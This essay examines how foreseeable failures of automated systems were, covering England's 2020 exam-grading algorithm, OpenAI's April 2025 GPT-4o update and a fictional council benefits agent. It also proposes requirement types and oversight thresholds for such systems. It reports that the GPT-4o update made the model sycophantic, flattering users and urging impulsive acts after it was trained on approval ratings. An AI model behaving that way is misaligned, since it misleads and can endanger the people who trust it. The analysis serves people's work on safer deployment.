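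The House of Commons Education Committee gave a further warning on 11 July in *Getting the grades they've earned* (2020). As Dickens reported in Schools Week, the committee said that inaccuracy and bias could deprive disadvantaged pupils of the results they deserved, and asked Ofqual to publish the model. In a letter, *Cancellation of 2020 exams and 2021 exams series* (2020), the committee's chair, Halfon, says that Sir Jon Coles, a former senior education official, told ministers the same month that hundreds of thousands of results could be wrong. An exam board says it also warned ministers two weeks before results day, although Tes' *Exam board 'warned DfE about grading problems in July'* (2020) reports that Ofqual called part of the board's account "astonishing".

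A-level results came out on 13 August. About 40 per cent were lower than the teachers' estimates, according to BBC News' *Ofqual warned grades system would not win public support*. Four days later Ofqual changed the rule so that pupils received their teachers' estimate unless the calculated grade was higher.

All of this was foreseeable. The model's output followed entirely from data that Ofqual already had, and the model did not learn in use or interact with anything. Schools had submitted more than five million grades and rankings by early June, two months before results day. A computer could have listed every pupil whose calculated grade was two or more grades below the teacher's, and somebody could have read through a few hundred of those cases.

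Ofqual tested 11 or 12 models on earlier years' data, which showed how well each model reproduced past exam results but not how far its grades would fall below those teachers had sent to the exam boards in 2020. Halfon calls the lack of a meaningful mock run the most striking failure. In the House of Commons Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services* (2020), Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told MPs that staff had looked for anomalies throughout June. They knew about high achievers at weak schools, whom one MP put at 0.2 per cent of pupils. Lawyers had advised that extra rules to protect these pupils would be arbitrary, so Ofqual left them to the appeals process.

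The wider inaccuracy was a bigger problem than the outliers. Halfon puts the model's accuracy at around 60 per cent, averaged across subjects. If each of a pupil's three A-level grades independently had a 60 per cent chance of being right, all three would be right about 22 per cent of the time (0.6³ ≈ 0.22). Errors for the same pupil may well have been correlated, which would raise that figure, but many pupils would still have had at least one wrong grade. Ofqual considered the model about as accurate as exam marking, which is also imperfect. Duong disagrees, at least for some subjects, in *How bad were Ofqual's grades*. A maths grade in 2018 had a 96 per cent chance of being correct, whereas the accuracy of the model's grades ranged from 50 to 75 per cent.

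Taylor gave MPs a good explanation of why people rejected the results. Suppose 1,000 pupils each have an 80 per cent chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 of them have a bad day in the exam and miss the grade. Without an exam, the algorithm had to choose which 200 would miss it, and each of them could reasonably say that they were an A-grade pupil. Taylor wrote in a letter, quoted in Civil Service World's *It's unlikely we could ever have delivered this policy successfully*, that the approach had failed even while "operating exactly as we had intended it to".

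The consultation was unlikely to reveal this because it asked about principles. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, which reviewed what happened in all four UK nations, found that when regulators tested public acceptability, they focused on how they would calculate grades rather than on what would happen to individuals. People may agree that past results are a fair guide and still be appalled by what using them does to the girl at the top of the chemistry class. Ofqual could have shown a panel the results of 20 anonymous pupils from 2019, with the grades they had earned beside those the model would have given them.

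One warning looks partly like a false alarm, because the review found that the gaps between richer and poorer pupils' results did not widen. But MPs pointed out that at grades C and above, the algorithm had cut poorer pupils' grades more often than richer pupils'. Both can be true, because the teachers' estimates were more generous to some groups than to others.

Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they did in July. In *How foreseeable was the A-level and GCSE fiasco, really?*, Rentoul argues that the education secretary had obviously heard the warnings, since Scotland's grading system had collapsed the week before, but believed he had fixed the problem by letting pupils appeal based on their mock exams. He and Ofqual could not agree on what counted as a valid mock result, and the plan failed within a weekend.

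### ChatGPT's flattery

A pupil with a wrong grade complains at once, but people are slower to object to a chatbot that flatters them, because they may enjoy the flattery.

Joseph Weizenbaum warned about this in 1976. He wrote that even brief contact with ELIZA, a simple program he had written at MIT in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist, had led perfectly normal people into delusional thinking. In 2021 Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind listed over-reliance on human-like chatbots among the risks of language models. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one. They also found that training a model on such preferences can make it more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear.

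On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April staff could see something was wrong, and the next day they began restoring the old version.

In one stage of training, a model writes answers, receives a score for each, and gradually learns to write answers that score well. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. The account says that for this update OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), which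 repeats OpenAI's first explanation, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. It also had experienced staff talk to the model. Some of them said it felt slightly off and were more concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI launched it because the user data and most of its automatic tests looked good, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It described the testers' unease a week after the release, so hindsight may have influenced the account, although a company has little reason to invent a warning that it ignored.

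The experts' warnings match the harm, and the 2023 finding also matches the mechanism almost exactly. The trigger was the new mix of signals, which only OpenAI's staff could have known about. The testers noticed the behaviour but could not name the harm.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. But none of the tests used to decide whether to launch measured it, so the rule had no effect on the decision. The company has since said that it will add such tests and block a launch over a model's behaviour even when the figures look good. It also admitted that it had not paid enough attention to how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Listening to users describe how they used it might have revealed this sooner than counting their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

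Some people allege far worse harm than flattery. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies responsibility. Seven more lawsuits followed in California that November, alleging that ChatGPT had fed users' delusions or failed to steer them away from suicide. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued the company with similar allegations, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). If the allegations are true, the harms match the old warnings about human-like systems. Not all of them can be blamed on the April update, because the boy died on 11 April, two weeks before OpenAI released it.

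### The five together

| Case | Who spoke, and when | What failed | Level of match | What came of the concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement robots | Two wheelchair users, October 2019, after robots had blocked them | Robots went on standing in people's way elsewhere. | Harm and most of the mechanism | Starship changed its software within three months. |
| Care robots | Older people and staff in Britain, 2022, after the failure in Japan | Robots made work for staff, and later left. | Harm, but not a forecast | None known |
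| Sepsis Watch | Doctors during development, and a researcher in 2018 | Nurses had to do work that nobody had planned. | Harm, in general terms | The nurses solved the problem themselves. |
| Exam grades | 12,623 respondents, April 2020, then MPs and officials | Pupils got grades that they and the public thought unfair. | All three levels, across different comments | Ofqual relied on appeals, then withdrew the grades. |
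| ChatGPT | Researchers from 1976, and testers in April 2025 | An update flattered users and encouraged impulsive acts. | Harm and mechanism | Good test results outweighed the testers' unease. |

Ofqual and OpenAI had the fullest warnings, and both heard them but trusted an average instead. Ofqual relied on its 54 per cent figure, and OpenAI on the users who liked the new model. An average can hide serious harm to a few people, and in both cases the useful information was in remarks from a minority. In the first three cases, as far as the records show, the people who would be harmed had little part in the discussion beforehand. In all five, a better method for imagining the future would have helped much less than a wheelchair user on the route, a nurse with a telephone or a list of pupils whose grades had dropped.

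These cases don't show that most failures are foreseeable, because each needed a dated record of a warning to be included. That requirement excludes failures nobody imagined, which are the ones a workshop would find hardest to foresee. The systems were also fairly simple in the ways that mattered, since one failure involved a robot standing still and another a formula that worked as its designers had specified.

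Famous failures distort the comparison further because they lead to inquiries, and investigators look for people who foresaw the problem. When they have more than 12,000 responses to search, they will nearly always find some. Like any comparison that starts from failures, this one also omits false alarms and successful precautions.

Researchers could avoid most of this by starting with every public consultation on an automated system in a given year. They could record the concerns before anyone knew the outcome, then follow all the systems for five years, including the uneventful ones. They could then count the failures that no respondent had mentioned, which is impossible with the five cases here.

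## Requirements that hold when the behaviour is unknown

In 2020, Ofqual prescribed in detail how to calculate each pupil's grade but set no limit on how far the grade could fall below the teacher's estimate. Such a limit would have applied whatever the formula produced, whereas a prescribed procedure depends on how well the people who wrote it foresaw its results. Harel and colleagues describe a similar choice for someone hiring a cleaning robot, who could specify actions (where and how to sweep), objects (what kinds of dirt to remove) or results (how the floor should look afterwards). Requirements can also limit where a system works and how many people it can affect, or set out in advance what its owner must do when something goes wrong.

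### Seven types of requirement

| Type | What participants must know | How to check it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed action | The right action in each situation | Compare the system's log with the rule | A situation arises in which the action is wrong. |
| Outcome limit | Which results they can't accept | Measure the result | Nobody named the harm, or nobody can measure it in time. |
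| Limit on exposure (fleet size, place, speed) | Who is most at risk, and how much harm people could absorb | Count the machines, places or people | Harm happens within the limit, or the owner raises the limit too soon. |
| Duty to detect and report | What trouble would look like, and who should hear of it | Plant a fault and see whether it reaches the report | The figures leave out the worst cases. |
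| Response time for human help | How fast a problem gets worse | Make test calls, including many at once | Nobody calls, or everybody does. |
| Condition for stopping or withdrawing | What would outweigh the benefits, and who would do the work instead | Rehearse a stop | Nobody can do the work without the system, or stopping does harm, as it did with San Francisco's robotaxis. |
| Complaint and redress | What people could lose, and how they would complain | Follow test complaints to the end | People don't know that the system harmed them, or money can't repair the harm. |

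Requirements that prescribe actions rely on the most assumptions about behaviour. Requirements that limit outcomes depend instead on knowledge of harm. The other five kinds depend mainly on knowledge of people and organisations, which a workshop can usually supply.

In a related legal debate, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that fixed regulatory barriers are unrealistic for AI. Society for Risk Analysis' *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025) explains that they prefer a flexible "leash", under which regulators make companies manage their own risks. This is a good argument against prescribing an AI system's every action, but a weaker one against fixed limits on outcomes, which let the company choose how to meet them. A company that sets its own limits may also make them lenient.

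### An AI agent for housing-benefit letters

Suppose a council pays housing benefit, which helps people on low incomes with their rent, and wants an AI agent to deal with the letters. The agent would read each letter, update the claim, ask for missing documents and reply. Housing officers would still make the decisions. The council holds a workshop with tenants, officers, a landlord and a welfare adviser, who agree on one requirement of each type. (The example is fictional, and so are its numbers.)

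| Type | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Prescribed action | The agent answers every letter within two working days and lists any missing documents. |
| Outcome limit | No claim waits more than 21 days for an officer's decision. |
| Limit on exposure | For the first three months, the agent handles at most 200 claims, none of them from tenants facing eviction. |
| Duty to detect and report | Each week, the council sends a tenants' panel the average time from claim to decision. |
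| Response time | An officer replies within one working day when the agent or a tenant asks for a person. |
| Condition for stopping | If two claims pass 21 days in the same week, the council switches the agent off within an hour and officers take over. |
| Redress | Tenants can complain by telephone, and the council pays any late benefit and the charges caused by the delay. |

The landlord and the welfare adviser supplied the 21-day figure, because they know when unpaid rent becomes serious. The officers supplied the limit of 200 claims. If each claim brings a letter every ten working days, officers would have to answer 20 letters a day after a stop, which they could manage. With 8,000 claims they would face 800 a day, so the council can't safely raise the limit without keeping more people on standby.

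Nobody at the workshop listed what can happen when tenants use AI assistants to answer their post. For example, an assistant asks the council whether a bank statement from May will do. The agent says yes, and asks for June's as well. The assistant then asks whether June's must show the account number, and the exchange continues like this several times a day. Each new letter returns the claim to "awaiting information", so it never reaches an officer, while the tenant believes the assistant is dealing with it.

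Either program would look fine if an engineer tested it without the other. *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences* (Van de Poel, 2023) distinguishes ignorance from indeterminacy, where an effect depends on things that have yet to happen. The loop between the two programs is partly indeterminate because it depends on which assistants tenants choose after the workshop.

The rule about answering letters makes things worse, because the agent follows it perfectly and keeps the exchange going. The response-time requirement never applies, because neither program requests a person. The weekly report doesn't show the problem either, because an undecided claim has no time to decision and is left out of the average. The average may even improve as the awkward claims drop out.

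The outcome limit works because a claim is late on day 21 whatever the cause, and a second late claim that week stops the agent. If 3 per cent of claims get caught in such loops, the exposure limit means that six households are affected. It would have been 240 if the agent had started with all 8,000 claims. The council then pays what it owes. Nobody had to foresee two programs writing to each other for these limits to work, but the tenants still waited three weeks. A weekly list of the ten oldest undecided claims would have been a better report than the average.

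An invented test like this is easy to pass, because its author can choose a behaviour that the requirements cover. But suppose a woman writes that she is moving out on the 14th and asks how to claim on her own. The agent promptly sends an accurate reply to the address on her claim, where her violent partner opens it. The requirements don't cover this behaviour, because no claim is late and so no limit applies.

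With outcome limits, participants don't have to predict the system's behaviour, but they still have to think of the harm it could cause. Without knowing anything about AI, somebody from a women's refuge could have foreseen that a letter might reveal a tenant's plans to the wrong person, since a human clerk might make the same mistake. The council could then have required that its letters never reveal a tenant's plans to anybody the tenant hasn't agreed to tell.

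### New technology as a social experiment

The council's three-month trial might reveal problems that the workshop missed, but only by exposing real tenants to them. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, Van de Poel (2015) calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of using it to judge its risks and benefits. Robot swarms fit this definition, unlike a new bridge of a familiar design. Introducing such a technology is a social experiment, even if nobody calls it one, because some of its effects will appear only in use. Van de Poel therefore wants society to experiment deliberately, in small steps, and under ethical conditions.

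Van de Poel developed sixteen conditions after comparing three codes for research on human subjects, including the Nuremberg Code. They are meant to guide an argument about whether an experiment is acceptable, and a strong enough moral reason can override any of them.

| Purpose | Conditions | In the housing trial |
|---|---|---|
| Limit harm | Use other reasonable ways to learn first; monitor; be able and willing to adapt or stop; contain risks; scale up gradually; stay flexible and avoid lock-in; don't undermine resilience | Try the agent on last year's letters first, and keep officers who can do the work. |
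| Do good and assign responsibility | Have reason to expect a social benefit; make clear who is responsible for what | Name the manager who can switch the agent off. |
| Respect people's choices | Inform them; get approval from a democratic body; let them influence the experiment; let them withdraw | Councillors vote on the trial, and any tenant can choose a human officer. |
| Be fair | Protect vulnerable people; share hazards and benefits fairly; reverse harm or compensate for it | Leave out tenants facing eviction. |

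Medical researchers ask each patient for informed consent, but this is hard to apply to technology. The council can't identify everybody the agent may affect, such as the partner of somebody who writes in. Even if it could, each of them would have a veto, however much everybody else stood to gain. To give informed consent, they would also need to know about risks that nobody has discovered. Van de Poel replaces individual consent with democratic approval, and adds conditions on influence, withdrawal and fairness so that a majority can't impose the risks on a few.

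Withdrawal protects people only if they can bear its consequences. Hosseini, Nyholm and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace*, apply the conditions to warehouses and point out that employees may feel obliged to accept tracking that is officially voluntary. A tenant whose rent is due on Friday will not choose a human officer if that means waiting another fortnight. The council should therefore require the same waiting time whether or not people withdraw.

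Some philosophers reject the comparison with experiments. *What is the Point of Thinking of New Technologies as Social Experiments?* (Peterson, 2017) criticises three possible reasons for adopting it. *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, by Kroes, argues that introducing a technology is not an experiment in the scientific sense. According to the *Editors' Overview* of a collection on the subject, Kroes's main point is that control loses its usual meaning when what is being studied includes society.

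The council may not be able to tell whether claims are slow because of the agent or because two officers are off sick. It could avoid much of this problem by randomly assigning 200 of 400 suitable claims to the agent and the rest to officers, then comparing the two groups. That would be close to an ordinary experiment, but it couldn't show what would happen once every tenant had an assistant.

### Harms that are irreversible or slow to appear

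The woman whose partner read the letter raises the more serious objection that learning from mistakes is a poor plan if one mistake can get somebody killed.

*Reversible Experiments* (Bergen, 2015) sets two conditions for a reversible technology: people must be able to stop developing and using it, and they must be able to undo its undesirable consequences. Bergen applies these conditions to plans to bury highly radioactive waste deep underground and finds that burial meets neither. Decades of research, regulation and institutional commitment make it hard to switch to another method. The waste also becomes harder to recover as workers seal the tunnels, until the site closes perhaps a century after the first waste goes in. But signs that the site is performing badly, or a technique for making the waste harmless, may well come after it closes.

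The council could much more quickly lose its ability to stop using the system, as the hospital with delivery robots did when it sold its trolleys and moved its porters. Once the officers have other jobs and the old software licence has lapsed, the contract will still contain the condition for stopping, but nobody will be able to act on it.

Van de Poel recommends storing earlier versions of an AI system so that its owner can go back to one if the system develops badly, but accepts that some consequences cannot be reversed. The council could restore last month's agent in a few minutes, but doing so would not return a flat to a family that had already been evicted.

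Gradual scaling is also a poor way to detect rare or slow harms. If one claim in a thousand leads to a disaster, a trial of 200 claims has an 82 per cent chance of including no disasters (0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82). For slow harms, suppose the agent slightly overstates some tenants' incomes, leaving them a few pounds short each month, and the arrears take a year to become serious. If the council doubles the number of claims every three months, the agent will be handling 3,200 claims instead of 200 by the time anybody notices.

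The council therefore has to treat irreversible harms differently. It could require an officer to read any letter about a change of household before the agent sends it, even though this is slow and most such letters are harmless. For slow harms, it could let the number of claims grow only after the first tenants have been in the trial for a year. Both precautions require somebody to suspect the harm, or at least to have some idea of how long it might take to appear. Van de Poel also wants other reasonable tests to come before any experiment on society, so experiments can only supplement foresight.

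### Asking people again after release

Re-elicitation means returning to stakeholders once the system is in use and revising the requirements based on what it has done. *Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard et al., 2025) proposes that citizens share decisions in five phases of an AI system's life: framing the problem, design, implementation, deployment and maintenance. During deployment, participants should ask how long a model counts as valid and what triggers a redesign or a return to an earlier version. During maintenance, they should ask who pays for audits and how people renew their consent when the system's functions change. Citizen assemblies or standing committees could recommend changing, suspending or retiring the system.

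These are the right questions, but Mushkani and colleagues leave each project to answer them. The housing council could agree on a list of events after which it would reconsider particular requirements.

| Event | What the council reopens |
|---|---|
| A claim passes 21 days | The rule or procedure that let it happen |
| The supplier updates the model | The description that people agreed to, and every test based on it |
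| The council wants to handle more claims | The limit on exposure and the plan for stopping |
| The agent gets a new power, such as telephoning tenants | The original approval |
| Somebody reports a harm that no requirement mentions | The outcome limits |
| Six months pass without any of these | All seven requirements |

The last row is there because a quiet six months may only mean that the reports are looking in the wrong place.

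The council should ask some of the original participants, who know what they meant by each requirement, and people who have dealt with the agent since. It should try especially hard to reach tenants who stopped writing, because they may have given up. Everyone it asks needs to see real letters with the names removed. These should come from twenty of the claims with the longest waits, to show how bad things can get, and from twenty claims chosen at random, to show how common that is.

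People may also have changed their minds. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, a study of biofuels, describes "moral learning", in which people find out how their values work in practice. Tenants who insisted on a human officer might discover that telling a machine about their debts is less embarrassing.

Mushkani and colleagues based their proposal partly on four three-hour workshops in Montréal with 20 researchers, practitioners and advocates. One participant said that monthly meetings would last only if the budget paid for childcare and travel. No lay citizens took part in the workshops, and nobody has yet tried the whole proposal on a working system.

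An article on the OECD's AI policy site, *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, argues that the field has good methods for involving people in design but few institutions that give them authority after launch. Its author's team is building a voice-based system for reporting crises in Malawi, with community councils to oversee data, model updates and deployment. Travel, translation and payments to participants already cost more than a typical AI development budget allows. Such councils may also be too slow in an emergency. The housing council could let any officer stop the agent at once, but require the tenants' panel to agree before it starts again.

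### Thresholds of surprise and regret

A committee can't watch an agent every minute. *Regret Dominates Surprise* (Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) describes a method that uses workshops to help decide in advance when an agent may carry on alone, when it must be more careful and when it must hand over to a person. Participants start from the question "How could the system succeed functionally but fail ethically or safely?" They then fill in a five-field template, which would suit the letter to the shared address well.

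| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Context | A tenant writes that she is leaving a shared home. |
| Action chosen | The agent replies by post. |
| Actual outcome | Her partner reads the reply. |
| Alternative action | The agent passes her letter to an officer. |
| Better outcome | The officer reaches her privately. |

Surprise is a yes-or-no signal. It switches on when an observation differs from every outcome that the engineers modelled by more than a margin set in the workshop. Regret is a score from 0 to 1, and the engineers write its thresholds into the requirements. The score is the smaller of 1 and P × S / T:

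- P = 0.1e^(0.15n), where n is the number of recent prompts, because repeated interruptions annoy people more and more.
- S = 0.5L + 0.3R + 0.2A, where L is the person's response time divided by the expected time, R is how often they refuse and A is how often they give up.
- T stands for trust. It starts at 1 and falls as regret builds up.

In the paper's example, a care-home resident takes 15 seconds to respond instead of five, so L is 3. With R at 0.2 and A at 0.1, S is 1.58. After five unanswered prompts, with T at 0.6, regret is about 0.56. The default regret threshold is 0.6, or 0.4 where lives are at stake. When regret reaches the threshold, the agent must interrupt its current task or switch to a safe mode. At a higher, critical threshold, it must hand over to a person. If surprise is flagged but regret is low, the agent can slow down, gather more information or notify somebody. Repeated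 surprises automatically trigger re-elicitation, in which the engineers revisit the requirements.

The regret score measures people's reluctance rather than harm. The care-home robot's 3 a.m. reminders got quick answers, which would have lowered the score and led the gate to allow more of them. In the housing loop, the tenants' assistants reply within minutes and never refuse, so the score would be slow to rise there too. The surprise signal might help in both cases, but only if somebody had thought to compare the time of the reminders, or the number of letters, with what the engineers expected.

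Almohammadi and colleagues tested the method in 100 simulated runs of 100 steps each. At every step there was a 70 per cent chance that the user would resist and a 20 per cent chance of a surprise. They then froze the surprise sensor to see whether regret alone would reveal the danger.

| Version | Runs ending in silent failure | Average step of first intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0% | 4.1 |
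| Regret, with trust held constant | 34% | 28.7 |
| Surprise only | 96% | 72.0 |

The surprise-only version depended on the sensor the researchers had frozen, so its failure was predictable. The simulation was more useful for testing thresholds. At a threshold of 0.8, two of the five safety properties held in only 1 per cent of runs, and Almohammadi and colleagues conclude that this setting is unsafe.

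They also replayed 208 scenarios from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, with seven language models. Only two improved. Claude Haiku 4.5's refusal rate rose from 84.1 to 90.9 per cent, and GPT-OSS-120B's from 95.5 to 100 per cent. The other five refused less than 7 per cent of the tasks and changed by at most 0.6 percentage points. (The paper gives the total as 208, but it describes 44 behaviours in four versions each, which makes 176, and a rate of 95.5 per cent is possible with 176 scenarios but not with 208.)

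Almohammadi and colleagues infer that the method strengthens a model's existing safety training but can't replace it. They may be right, but they scored the five weak models differently, by searching chat replies for phrases such as "I refuse", so a reply that the model had no access to the necessary tools counted as compliance. They also applied the gate to recordings afterwards, so it didn't affect what any agent did.

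We learn even less about unknown behaviour from the replay. It had no users whose response times could supply L, so the researchers assigned each category a severity score instead, such as 9.5 for cybercrime, 6 for fraud and 4 for copyright. Somebody therefore had to know what kind of harm a task involved before the gate could score it. With the default formula, and no refusals or abandoned tasks, regret reaches 0.6 at the second action for cybercrime, the fifth for fraud and the seventh for copyright. An agent that could commit fraud in four actions would finish before the gate closed.

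### What a simulation can show about unknown behaviour

A simulation shows what follows from the rules and conditions it is given, which can include behaviour that nobody expected. If the housing council's engineers connected the agent to a few popular AI assistants and ran last year's claims through them, they would probably see the endless letters within an afternoon. They could then change the rules and run it again without making any tenant wait. But if nobody thought to include the assistants, the endless letters would not appear, however many claims the engineers simulated.

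A simulation may also be wrong about things it does include. Harel and colleagues list faithful simulation among the main unsolved problems for autonomous systems. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot for grasping space debris that had 20 requirements. Some seemed satisfied in simulation, but tests on a physical robot exposed the limits of the hardware. Software monitoring the robot as it worked detected faults, but the researchers had introduced those faults themselves, so they knew what to look for.

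Much of the research on AI agents has not been tested outside simulation. *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (2026) reviewed 112 papers about using such agents for social good: 46 were purely conceptual, 33 used only simulations, 23 reported small tests and five reported field deployments. According to the review, early work needs simulation and deploying a system too soon can hurt people, but a simulation can't establish that a community benefits. The housing council could use a simulation to choose its thresholds and rule out bad settings before the trial. It would still need the 200 real claims to find out what its tenants and their assistants write back.
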